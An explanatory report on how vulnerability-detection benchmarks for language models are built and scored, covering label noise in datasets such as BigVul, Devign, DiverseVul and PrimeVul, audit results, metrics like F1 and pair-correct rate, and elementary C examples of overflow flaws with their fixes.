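# How vulnerability-detection benchmarks underestimate and overestimate language models

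## How vulnerability detectors are tested

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break its security. Programmers have long looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and running automatic checkers, and more recently by using machine-learning models, especially large language models. A vulnerability-detection benchmark measures how well a model detects them. In the classic form, testers ask the model whether each of a set of code samples contains a vulnerability, then score its answers against an answer key.

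People use these scores to make decisions. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that now appears in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, for models such as Claude, Kimi and GLM. A company choosing a security tool may compare products by score, and anyone estimating how much a model would help attackers needs similar measurements. A score that is too high can lead the company to buy a tool that overwhelms its engineers with false alarms, while one that is too low can make a dangerous model look harmless.

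### A vulnerability and its fix

Here is an invented function in the language C, of the sort a server might use to read a user's name from a network packet:

```c
void read_name(const char *packet, size_t len) {
    char name[16];
    memcpy(name, packet, len);
    register_user(name, len);
}
```

The function sets aside 16 bytes of memory for the name, then copies `len` bytes into that space, whatever `len` happens to be. If an attacker sends a name of 200 bytes, the copy runs past the end of the space and overwrites whatever lies next to it. This is an out-of-bounds write. According to MITRE's *CWE-787*, the standard reference entry on the subject, the consequences range from a crash to the attacker's own commands running on the machine. One line before the copy repairs it:

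```c
    if (len > sizeof(name)) return;
```

Whether the original function is vulnerable depends on code the example leaves out. If all the code that calls `read_name` already rejects names longer than 16 bytes, no attacker can trigger the overflow. A vulnerability is context-dependent if you have to look at code or conditions outside the function to tell whether it exists.

Two public catalogues cover vulnerabilities and the types of weakness behind them. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a catalogue number for one known vulnerability in particular versions of a particular product. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) explains that CVEs are meant to ensure that two parties discussing a vulnerability mean the same one. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a category of weakness, such as out-of-bounds write (CWE-787). One CWE can underlie many CVEs, according to MITRE's *Frequently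 Asked Questions (FAQ)*. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that new CVE entries for the year had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

Programmers record changes to their code as a series of commits. The commit that adds the length check to `read_name` is its fixing commit, and a CVE entry or bug report often links to it. Most vulnerability datasets are built from these links.

### From fixing commits to an answer key

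A benchmark may need hundreds of thousands of labelled functions, far more than experts could check by hand. So dataset builders let the fixing commits do the labelling. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSEVUL*, described their procedure in enough detail to follow step by step:

1. Find reports of real vulnerabilities. They identified 29 websites that list security issues and kept the two with the most commits.
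2. Collect the linked commits. Discussions of a bug also link to the commit that introduced it, so they dropped links from comments containing "introduced" or "first included". They also went through every commit that changed ten or more functions by hand.
3. Download each project and extract the functions that the commit changed, in their old and new versions, plus the functions in the same files that it left alone.
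4. Label the old version of each changed function vulnerable. Label the new version, and all the untouched functions, safe.
5. Remove exact duplicates by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text.

From 7,514 commits in 797 projects this yielded 18,945 vulnerable functions and 330,492 safe ones.

Other datasets were built differently. Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, built the widely used BigVul by following links from the CVE catalogue to the code-hosting site GitHub, which yielded 3,754 vulnerabilities from 348 projects. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, selected commits whose messages contained security-related keywords, and four security researchers then spent about 600 hours deciding which of these really fixed a vulnerability. The researchers judged each commit as a whole, and every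 function changed in it was given the same label. Devign's safe functions are those changed in commits that fixed no vulnerability, whereas DiverseVul uses repaired functions and the unchanged functions around them.

All of these recipes assume that any function changed by a fixing commit was vulnerable. Suppose the programmer who repairs `read_name` also edits a logging function in the same commit so that it records rejected names. The old logging function is then labeled "vulnerable", though nothing was wrong with it. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption flawed, and experts who checked samples by hand found many such errors. The opposite error is also possible, because functions that the fix left unchanged are labeled safe but may contain undiscovered flaws. Both kinds of incorrect label are called label noise.

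### Testing single functions

Function-level detection is the oldest type of test still in use. The model sees one function, without the rest of the program, and labels it vulnerable or not. Before Devign, researchers often used artificial test programs. Zhou and colleagues complained that these were far simpler than real code and that some contained the words "good" or "bad", so a model could score well by reading the word. Such a word is a spurious feature, a property of the data that correlates with the label but has nothing to do with the flaw. Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul replaced the artificial programs with real code but kept the yes-or-no labels.

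To see how testers turn the answers into a score, take an invented test with 1,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable:

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the function | 15 true positives | 35 false positives | 50 |
| Model clears the function | 5 false negatives | 945 true negatives | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- **Precision** is the share of the model's alarms that are right: 15 of 50, or 30%.
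- **Recall** is the share of the vulnerable functions that the model catches: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of the safe functions that the model wrongly flags: 35 of 980, or 3.6%.
- **Flag rate** is the share of all functions that the model calls vulnerable, right or wrong: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 0.43. It is high only when both parts are high.

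Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 96% here, but a model that called every function safe would get 98%. When Zhou and colleagues ran Cppcheck, an ordinary code checker, on test sets in which 10% of the functions were vulnerable, it found no vulnerabilities in three of the four projects, yet its accuracy on those three was between 75% and 89%.

F1 avoids that problem, but it depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the test set. On Devign's combined data, where nearly half the functions are vulnerable, Zhou and colleagues' model had an F1 of 73%. When vulnerable functions made up only 10%, its F1 was 27%, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Vulnerable functions are rare in working software, so a detector can perform far worse in use than its score on a balanced test suggests.

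Users notice false positives most. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested had a false positive rate of 3.5%. In a project with 20,000 functions, nearly all of them safe, that means about 700 false alarms that somebody must read. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed the Vulnerability Detection Score, which is the share of vulnerabilities a model misses when its false positive rate is held to at most 0.5%, so a lower score is better.

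### Testing pairs

A model can also do well on single functions by learning what risky code tends to look like, for instance that it is long or handles memory directly. Ding and colleagues designed a paired test to expose this in their PrimeVul dataset. The model must judge both a vulnerable function and the same function after its fix. The two versions in each of the 5,480 pairs share at least 80% of their text, so general appearance helps little. For `read_name`, the right answer would depend on whether the one added line is present.

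Each pair has four possible outcomes:

| Verdict on the vulnerable version | Verdict on the fixed version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Safe | Pair-correct |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Both called vulnerable |
| Safe | Safe | Both called safe |
| Safe | Vulnerable | Reversed |

The pair-correct rate is the share of pairs in which the model flags the vulnerable function and not the fixed one. It is hard to game. A model that flags every function gets an F1 of 0.67, because it finds every vulnerable function and half of its alarms are right, but its pair-correct rate is zero. A model that ignores the code and flags functions at random with probability *p* gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. A rate well above 25% means the model is responding to the fix, though not necessarily for the right reason.

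Pairing a vulnerable function with its patched version doesn't supply missing context. If the callers of `read_name` already check the length, both versions are safe, but a model that labels both as safe is marked wrong.

### Searching whole repositories

In 2024, testers began to include the repository, the full collection of a project's files. *VulEval* (2024) kept the function-level question but added the tasks of predicting which other code bears on the function and judging the function with that code's help. JitVul, a later benchmark, tested agents, which are models given tools, files and repeated attempts by software called a scaffold. These agents could fetch the code around a function. In both benchmarks, the testers had still chosen the function beforehand, as Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *VulnGym*.

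VulnGym removes that help. It covers 184 published security advisories from 23 projects, divided into 408 separate routes to a flaw. The agent receives the repository and the advisory's title and description. It must name the place where an attacker's input can enter, the operation where the damage happens and the path between them. Both end points must lie within five lines of the reference answer. Ji and colleagues require this because an agent can give the right label while pointing at the wrong defect. RepoPairBench, the benchmark presented in *DREA* (2026), addresses the same problem by placing pairs of vulnerable and fixed code in their repositories and checking whether the model's reasoning matches the documented flaw.

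*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent less information. The agent gets a repository and a general description of one CWE, with no hint of a specific flaw, and must return the affected files. It then gets the repository after the fix, where it should report nothing. The benchmark has 500 such tasks, and the best of 27 models had an F1 of 0.229 for naming the right files.

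Part of this poor result comes from the test's rules. The agent may run only 15 terminal commands per task. The answer key contains only the files changed by one recorded fix, so an agent that finds a different, real flaw of the same category gets no credit. On the repaired repositories, the rules work in the agent's favor, because using up the budget without answering counts as correctly reporting nothing.

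### Demanding a working attack

The most demanding test requires a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the vulnerability, usually by crashing the program. For `read_name`, that would be a packet with an overlong name. In CyberGym's main task, the agent gets a written description of a known vulnerability and the code from before the fix. Wang and colleagues then run the agent's PoC on both versions of the program and accept it only if the old version crashes and the fixed one does not. This differential check replaces labellers' judgement with something a computer can observe, but it misses flaws that do not cause a detectable crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 920 vulnerabilities in 139 projects and covers finding the flaw, triggering it and writing the repair.

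### When a score is too high or too low

A score overestimates a model if it is higher than the model's ability warrants, and underestimates it if it is lower. But readers take these scores as measures of at least three different abilities.

- **Recognising a flaw in given code.** Somebody has already picked out the function, and the model only has to judge it.
- **Finding a flaw in a large program.** Priyanshu and colleagues separate this sharply from recognition, since the model must work out which code deserves a look in the first place.
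- **Being useful to a defender.** The model's reports must be right often enough, and few enough, that an engineer will keep reading them, and they must contain enough evidence to act on.

A benchmark score that is a fair measure of one ability can be a badly wrong measure of another. A score of 90 per cent on well-labelled single functions may be a fair estimate of how well a model recognises vulnerabilities. It is probably much too high as an estimate of how the model would do with a million lines of unfamiliar code, because the testers had already picked out the functions to check. Benchmarks can also underestimate a model. One that does badly on isolated functions may do better in a real project, where it can open the callers and see whether they check the input's length.

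Even when the target is settled, a single flaw in a benchmark can raise or lower scores, depending on how the model behaves. Suppose 100 functions are labelled "vulnerable" but 40 of them are safe. A model that judges every function correctly flags only 60 and scores 60%. A model that flags all 100 scores 100%, although it is right about only 60.

Priyanshu and colleagues observe that a test using only vulnerable repositories can favour models that report vulnerabilities often, while a test using only repaired ones can favour models that rarely report any. To tell whether a flawed benchmark scores a given model too high or too low, one therefore also needs to know how the model tends to answer, starting with how often it reports vulnerabilities.

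## What experts found when they checked the datasets by hand

Auditors measure label noise directly by drawing labelled functions at random, reading each one together with the commit that changed it, and counting the wrong labels. The work is slow, so they have mostly checked only 50 to 100 functions per dataset. Even these small samples revealed serious labelling problems in the most popular datasets.

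### A first count of wrong labels

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) audited four datasets labelled in different ways. BigVul relies on public vulnerability reports and Devign on developers' commit messages. D2A relies on an automatic code checker and counts code as vulnerable if the checker's warning about it disappears after a bug-fixing commit. Juliet is a collection of artificial programs written to contain known flaws.

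Two of the authors independently examined 70 functions from each dataset, all labelled vulnerable. They read the report or fixing commit behind each label and judged whether the changed lines were related to the flaw. They did not check whether an attacker could exploit it. All of Juliet's labels were correct, as expected for code written to be vulnerable. The labels were wrong for 20% of the functions from Devign, 46% from BigVul and 71% from D2A. D2A had the most errors because most of its checker's warnings were false alarms, and because its builders' software often misclassified ordinary commits as security fixes when their messages contained words like "memory".

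Croft and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the "safe" labels, because nobody can establish by reading a function that it has no flaw. Some wrong "safe" labels were found anyway, because BigVul contained some functions twice with opposite labels. BigVul's builders had labeled these functions safe because a commit left them unchanged, and someone later reported vulnerabilities in them. Only about 0.1% of BigVul's entries conflict in this way, but that figure doesn't include flaws that are still undiscovered.

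The same researchers also looked for duplicates, meaning functions with the same label that are identical or differ by only a few statements. Their abstract says 17 to 99% of entries are duplicates, but their breakdown by dataset gives 10% for Devign, 17% for BigVul, 84% for Juliet and 98% for D2A. Duplicates can inflate a score when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, because the model can then remember the answer.

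To measure the effect of duplicates, Croft and colleagues trained LineVul, a detector built on a language model for code, and removed every test function that had a near-copy in the training data. LineVul's recall fell from 63% to 5% on D2A and from 43% to 40% on Devign, and stayed at about 76% on BigVul. Duplicates therefore accounted for nearly all of LineVul's apparent skill on D2A, but they barely affected its recall on BigVul, even though they were not rare there.

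### A stricter audit of the same datasets

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, first examined how much research relies on these datasets' labels. They collected 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published from 2020 to 2024 in leading software engineering and security conferences and journals. Of these, 88% treated the problem as function-level detection. BigVul and Devign each appeared in 36 papers, and 53 papers used at least one of BigVul, Devign and the ReVeal dataset.

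The authors then drew 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. Two authors, with three and five years' experience in software security research, read the fixing commit for every function and the CVE entry where there was one. Each recorded whether the function was the source of a vulnerability, or gave up on that function after 15 minutes. They settled disagreements by discussion. The work took more than 150 hours.

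Experts checked 100 functions from each dataset and found that only 47 from Devign, 39 from BigVul and 65 from DiverseVul were vulnerable. With samples this small, each percentage could be off by about ten points in either direction.

Before discussion, the two researchers agreed on 82% of the functions, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This is respectable by the usual standards, but the two specialists still initially disagreed on nearly one function in five, even with the patch in front of them, and a model taking the test is given only the function.

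### Where the false labels come from

Risse and colleagues sorted the false labels by cause:

| Cause | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commit did not fix a vulnerability | 13 (21%) | 27 (54%) | 1 (3%) |
| The fix elsewhere required a change to this function | 29 (48%) | 19 (38%) | 23 (66%) |
| The change had nothing to do with the fix | 19 (31%) | 4 (8%) | 11 (31%) |

The middle row covers what they call structural changes. A programmer might fix an overflow by giving a function an extra parameter for the size of its buffer. Every function that calls it then has to pass that size, so the programmer edits them all in the same commit, and the dataset lists every caller as vulnerable. Better selection of commits won't remove such errors, because the commit is a security fix, and somebody still has to work out which of the changed functions contained the vulnerability.

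A commit to the zstd compression library shows how labels can be wrong. The commit changes four functions, and BigVul labels all four vulnerable, but in three of them the programmer only added debugging messages. In the fourth, the programmer added a check that the output buffer still has room. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses this commit as a worked example for an audit in which an AI agent tests labels by running the code.

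The agent built the library as it stood before and after the commit, then gave both versions an input that left no room in the buffer. In the old version, the function that lacked the check wrote one byte past the end of the buffer. The new version returned an error. The other three functions ran during the same test without causing a fault, so BigVul has one right label and three wrong ones from this commit. The CVE entry's category was also wrong. It describes the flaw as a race condition, which depends on the timing of events, but the agent found a missing size check.

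At least some of Devign's 27 wrongly chosen commits are probably cases in which two groups of experts disagreed about what counts as a security fix. Risse and colleagues blame Devign's keyword search, but Zhou and colleagues had security researchers go through the commits that the search turned up. In old C code, it is often hard to tell an ordinary bug from a vulnerability, especially when the commit message is one vague sentence.

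The auditors also disagree about what caused the false labels. Croft and colleagues traced 47% of BigVul's false labels to commits that fixed no vulnerability, while Risse and colleagues traced only 21% to such commits. Croft and colleagues attributed much of the problem to entries from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. These entries make up 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions and often link to the wrong commit.

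### Why the audits give different numbers

Chen and colleagues had also checked a sample of labels when they built DiverseVul, so there are three manual audits of overlapping datasets, plus the one by Zhang and Chen's agent. The shares of "vulnerable" labels that each found correct are these:

| Audit | When a label counts as correct | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | The change is relevant to the reported flaw; unclear cases count as correct | 80% | 54% | – |
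| Risse and colleagues | The function is the source of the flaw | 47% | 39% | 65% |
| Chen and colleagues | The flaw lies in this function and is not spread over several | – | 25% | 60% |
| Zhang and Chen | The agent triggered a security-relevant defect in the function | – | 40% | 56% |

The gap on Devign, 80% against 47%, is far too wide to be sampling error. Croft and colleagues state that they checked only functions labelled vulnerable. This rules out one of the two explanations Risse and colleagues offer, that the check also included functions labelled "safe", whose labels are more often right.

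Differences in what counted as a correct label better explain the gap between the studies. Croft and colleagues counted unclear labels as correct, and one of their examples of an unclear case is a function that calls the flawed one. Risse and colleagues counted such a caller as safe, because repairing the flawed function makes the caller safe too. Chen and colleagues also rejected a label if the flaw could not be recognised from that function alone. On BigVul, the share of correct labels falls from 54% to 39% to 25% as the rule gets stricter. The 25% figure is unreliable, however, because the published percentages imply a sample of only 32 BigVul functions.

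According to Zhang and Chen, all 70 BigVul functions that Croft and colleagues checked are among the 100 that Risse and colleagues checked. The two teams gave the same verdict on 77% of those 70. Since they were reading the same code, their disagreements on the rest come from their rules and judgement.

The agent's audit is much larger, covering all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, DiverseVul and PrimeVul at a cost of about $60,000. The agent confirms a label by making the function misbehave in a way that matters for security. To reject a label, it must run the suspect lines under attack, observe no defect that the function caused, and explain from the source code why the label is wrong. In BigVul it confirmed 40% of the labels and rejected 43%. In DiverseVul it confirmed 56%, rejected 11% and could not settle most of the rest. In PrimeVul, whose builders had tightened the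 labelling, it confirmed 92%.

The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 77% of the BigVul functions where both reached a verdict, about as often as the two human teams agreed with each other. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent had triggered a real defect in a function that the human readers had cleared, usually because they thought the commit was not a security fix. The agent accepts any security-relevant defect, whether or not it is the one in the CVE entry, and does not have to show that an attacker could reach it. These disagreements suggest that manual audits miss some functions with flaws that their commits do not reveal.

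BigVul's "vulnerable" labels are often wrong under every rule. Even if all the functions that the agent left unsettled were vulnerable, only 57% of those labels would be right. The evidence on Devign is much less settled, because the two audits' results differ so much and the agent did not cover it.

### Flaws that one function cannot settle

Suppose somebody corrected every label. A yes-or-no question about a single function might still have no definite answer. Risse and colleagues illustrate this with CVE-2021-29599, a vulnerability in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The affected function divides a block of numbers into equal slices. Reduced to its essentials, it works like this:

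```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0)
        return ERROR;
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

The second line divides `input_size` by `num_splits` and checks the remainder to make sure the slices are equal in size. If `num_splits` is zero, this division crashes the program.

As with `read_name`, this is a vulnerability only if the dangerous value can get past the callers. In TensorFlow it could. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-29599* (2021), a copy of the public CVE record, explains that an attacker can craft a machine-learning model that makes the value zero. A careful reader can't learn this from the function alone, but can say that the function crashes when `num_splits` is zero. That answer is true and useful, but the benchmark accepts only "vulnerable" or "safe".

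Risse and colleagues re-examined the 151 functions they had judged truly vulnerable and found that none of the flaws could be identified from the function alone. In about half the cases, the flaw depended on the behavior of another function that the flawed one calls. In 40 to 47% of cases, varying by dataset, it depended on the values that callers pass in, as with `num_splits`. The few others depended on type definitions, global settings or the state of the machine.

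The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe, 30 from each dataset, and tried to imagine surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded with 82. They conclude from the two results that function-level detection is badly posed as a yes-or-no question.

The 82 functions are weaker evidence than the 151, for which the dangerous context really existed. A C function that takes a pointer, which is the address of something in memory, will usually crash if its caller passes an empty one, and programmers often treat preventing this as the caller's job. One example is `HTTP_Clone`, which the authors make vulnerable by inventing a program that passes it an empty pointer. By that standard, most C code is potentially vulnerable, including code that no attacker will ever manage to exploit.

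The Juliet dataset, in which Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels, has the same problem. Some of its programs include helper functions that write to memory without checking, which is dangerous only when the functions receive particular values. Identical copies of these functions appear under both the "vulnerable" and "safe" labels. A model must give the same answer for both copies, so it will get one wrong.

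Other estimates are lower than 151 out of 151. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge 138 vulnerable functions, and it classified 99 of them (72%) as needing evidence from outside the function. But the model was given a summary of the confirmed defect along with the code. It's much easier to find a function self-explanatory when you already know what is wrong with it, so 72% is probably too low.

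The programming language may matter too. The functions in the manual audits are mostly C code, where a typical flaw involves memory whose size was set elsewhere in the program. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, also object to yes-or-no labels but accept that some flaws do not depend on context. Their example is a function in the website software PublicCMS that cancels a payment. It checks that the payment belongs to the right site, but not that it belongs to the user cancelling it. That mistake is visible in the function itself, although a caller could have checked the owner first.

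In some cases it isn't clear which function should be labeled vulnerable. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (2024) found that flaws spanning several functions are common in C and C++ projects. According to Risse and colleagues' summary of its results, in about a quarter of the vulnerabilities studied, the programmer fixed one function while the damage happened in another. Sometimes the dataset contains only part of a function. Zhang and Chen found a BigVul entry that has only 23 lines of a 129-line function and leaves out the faulty memory access.

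Missing context can make a capable model look very inaccurate. If a model reported every condition under which a function would be dangerous, and testers counted each report as "vulnerable", it would catch all 151 vulnerable functions but also flag 82 of the 90 safe ones. Its false positive rate would be 91%, even though each warning was correct as a conditional statement. A model that didn't report the same risks would look far more precise.

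### Good scores from word counts

If a function alone is so rarely enough to tell whether it is vulnerable, the high scores reported on these datasets need an explanation. Risse and colleagues looked for one by training a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Its only input was how often each word occurred in a function, so it could not follow the code.

A classifier that uses only word counts cannot take the order of operations into account. Moving the length check in the repaired `read_name` from the previous section to after the copy makes the function vulnerable again but leaves its word counts unchanged. Training and testing the classifier took half an hour on a laptop.

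The table compares its F1 with that of the best published models Risse and colleagues found. The last column is a baseline calculated from the share of vulnerable functions they report for each dataset.

| Dataset | Best published model | Word counts only | Flagging every function |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

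Flagging every function as vulnerable scores almost nothing on BigVul, because fewer than 5% of its functions are labeled vulnerable, yet the word counter scored 0.86. Something in BigVul's vocabulary therefore correlates very closely with the labels.

The F1 figures on Devign are not very informative, though they look damning, because nearly half the functions are labelled vulnerable and a model that flags them all already gets 0.65. Accuracy is a better measure. Calling every function safe would give about 52%, while the word counter got 63% and the best published model got 68%. The word counter therefore achieves most of the best model's improvement over guessing, though that improvement is small.

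On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier did barely better than flagging everything as vulnerable, while the best model reached 0.48. That model must have picked up something this classifier could not get from word counts, which might be another spurious feature or some real understanding of the code.

Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that such shortcuts are available, not that published models use them. Elsewhere they call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for good scores. That is too strong, because a function can contain evidence of a vulnerability without settling whether there is one. A copy into a small buffer with no length check is more likely to be a vulnerability than the same copy with one, even if nobody can be sure without seeing the callers. Some word counts are also evidence, since functions that often call `memcpy` are riskier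 than functions that never touch memory. The experiment does show that a high score on BigVul is not evidence that a model understands code.

### The score of a perfect detector

The audits' figures and the definition of F1 are enough to calculate what a flawless detector would score on these benchmarks, although none of the studies includes this calculation.

Suppose that a share *a* of the "vulnerable" labels are right, and that all the "safe" labels are right. A perfect detector then has a precision of 1, because every function it flags is labelled "vulnerable". Its recall is only *a*, because it doesn't flag the mislabelled functions and the benchmark counts them as misses. Its F1 is therefore 2*a* ÷ (1 + *a*). With the shares that Risse and colleagues found, this is 0.56 on BigVul, 0.64 on Devign and 0.79 on DiverseVul.

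Now imagine a second detector that knows nothing about security but has learned the labelling habit. It can tell exactly which functions a supposed fixing commit will touch, and it flags those. On BigVul the two compare like this:

| Detector | F1 against BigVul's labels | F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Finds exactly the real vulnerabilities | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Finds exactly the functions that commits touched | 1.00 | 0.56 |

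Each gets the score that the other deserves.

The best published F1 on BigVul is 0.96, far above what a perfect detector could get. To reach 0.96, a model has to flag at least 92% of the functions labelled vulnerable. If only 39% of those labels are right, a model that catches every real vulnerability must also repeat at least 87% of the wrong labels. Even with Croft and colleagues' higher figure of 54% correct labels, a perfect detector would get only 0.70, and the most generous reading of the agent's results raises that to 0.72.

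The Devign scores don't establish that models have learned to copy label noise. The best published score, 0.68, is only slightly above the 0.64 expected of a perfect detector, and given the sampling error in *a*, a perfect detector could score anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.72. With Croft and colleagues' figure of 80%, it would score 0.89. If Risse and colleagues are right, though, Devign is a strange benchmark, because flagging every function would score 0.65, about the same as classifying every function correctly. On DiverseVul, the best model scores 0.48, well below the perfect detector's 0.79, so label noise could be lowering scores without models having learned to copy it.

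Undiscovered flaws would lower the perfect detector's score further, because it would flag them and the benchmark would count each one as a false alarm.

Croft and colleagues also found a model matching wrong labels when they ran LineVul on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these functions carried the label "vulnerable", so every alarm counted as correct under the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 71% of its alarms were correct on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 20% on D2A. Flagging every function would have given 80%, 54% and 29%. The samples are too small to show that LineVul did worse than flagging everything, but there is no sign that it could tell real vulnerabilities from mislabelled functions.

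Zhang and Chen repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They trained LineVul on BigVul's original labels, then scored the same predictions against both the original and the corrected labels. Precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47, while recall barely changed. The corrected test set also leaves out duplicates and functions whose labels the agent could not settle, so relabelling does not explain the whole drop. But when they also removed the functions whose "vulnerable" label the agent had rejected, precision rose to 0.76. These figures imply that for every ten real vulnerabilities LineVul flagged, it also flagged about eight functions that BigVul had wrongly labelled vulnerable.

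## Tests on cleaner data and unseen code

The audits showed that many labels in the popular datasets are wrong, but not how the same models would score on better data. To find out, researchers evaluate the same kinds of model after correcting the labels, removing duplicates, or switching to test code that the models are unlikely to have seen. Scores usually fall, sometimes by a huge amount. It is harder to determine which change caused the fall and whether the lower score is more accurate.

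### How PrimeVul was built

The best-known attempt is PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues put together in 2024. They merged BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar datasets, CVEfixes and CrossVul. They left out Devign because so many of its commits had nothing to do with security. They then labelled a function vulnerable only if it satisfied one of two rules:

- **OneFunc:** the function is the only one that a security commit changed.
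- **NVDCheck:** the function is named in the vulnerability's description in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of CVEs. If the description names only the file, the function counts if it is the only one in that file that the commit changed.

Both rules target commits that repair one function and adjust several others. The zstd commit from the previous section changed four functions, so OneFunc would reject them all. Three reviewers checked 50 functions labelled by each rule and found 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels correct. They accepted only 24% of Devign's labels, so leniency doesn't explain the high rates.

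The next problem was copied functions, which let a model answer from memory. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data, and in CVEfixes 18.9% did. DiverseVul's builders had removed duplicates by comparing hashes, but the figure was still 3.3%, because a single extra space gives the same code a different hash. Ding and colleagues stripped out spaces, tabs and line breaks before hashing, which brought the figure to zero.

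That means there are no exact copies, but there may be near-copies. If another project had borrowed `read_name` and renamed a variable, the hash would differ, but a model would probably still recognise the function. Near-copies usually inflate scores, though they can also lower them. A vulnerable function and its fixed version are near-copies with opposite labels, so a model that remembers the fixed version from training may wrongly label the vulnerable one as safe in the test.

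The last change was to split the data by date. Most earlier datasets assign functions to training and test sets at random, so a model can train on a repair made in 2020 and then be tested on a flaw from 2015. Programmers also often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and a random split spreads those functions across both sets. Ding and colleagues sorted the functions by commit date, trained on the oldest 80%, used the next 10% for tuning and tested on the newest 10%. They kept all functions from the same commit in the same set.

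PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. Its test set has 695 vulnerable and 25,216 safe functions.

### From 68% to 3%

The most quoted result concerns StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on labelled functions, and tested it in three combinations:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Vulnerabilities missed |
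|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 69.14% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% |

The last column is the Vulnerability Detection Score, which allows a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. A fine-tuned detector gives each function a number for how likely it is to be vulnerable, and the testers set the alarm threshold to stay within that limit. On PrimeVul's test set, 0.5% is about 126 false alarms. At that threshold, the model trained on PrimeVul catches about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions, so roughly one alarm in three is right.

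The published accuracy and F1 in the middle row imply that the model flagged about 83 of nearly 26,000 functions, and that about 12 of those were vulnerable. A lower threshold would have flagged more, but the last column shows that even at the 0.5% allowance the model would have caught only about 22 vulnerable functions.

Four other fine-tuned models did similarly, with F1 scores of 63–67% on BigVul but only 2–6% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul with heavier penalties for missing vulnerable functions raised one model's F1 by a few points, but it still missed about 90% of them when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%.

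On the paired test, GPT-4 prompted to reason step by step got 13% of pairs right, more than the 1 to 3% for models fine-tuned on PrimeVul but less than the 23% for random guessing. It got more pairs right than it reversed (8%), so it had a slight ability to recognize what the fixes did.

These figures are for models from 2024 or earlier that judged one function at a time, so they are weak evidence of what a current agent can do. They are still useful as evidence about BigVul, because the same training method on the same model gave such different scores.

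### How much of the fall each change explains

Ding and colleagues changed more than one thing at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed to the drop in F1, but their table allows a rough estimate. The drop from 68% to 3% reflects both a harder test and a mismatch between training and test data. When the training and test data both come from PrimeVul, F1 is 18%, so the drop from 68% to 18% is a fairer comparison of the two benchmarks.

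Some of that is arithmetic. Take a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and run it on 10,000 functions:

| Share vulnerable | Vulnerabilities caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 4.5% | 360 | 478 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The detector is equally good in every row. If *r* is its recall, *f* its false positive rate and *p* the share of functions that are vulnerable, its precision is *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). As *p* shrinks, false alarms make up more of what the detector flags. To keep a precision of 0.94 when 1% of functions are vulnerable, it would need to cut its false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.05%.

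About 5 or 6% of BigVul's functions are labeled vulnerable, depending on the version, compared with 2.7% of those in PrimeVul's test set. If StarCoder2 had kept the recall and false positive rate implied by its BigVul results, this difference alone would have lowered its F1 from 68% to about 56%. The share of missed vulnerabilities at a fixed false positive rate does not depend on the proportion of vulnerable functions, yet it rose from 69% to 90%. Most of the fall in F1 therefore has other causes.

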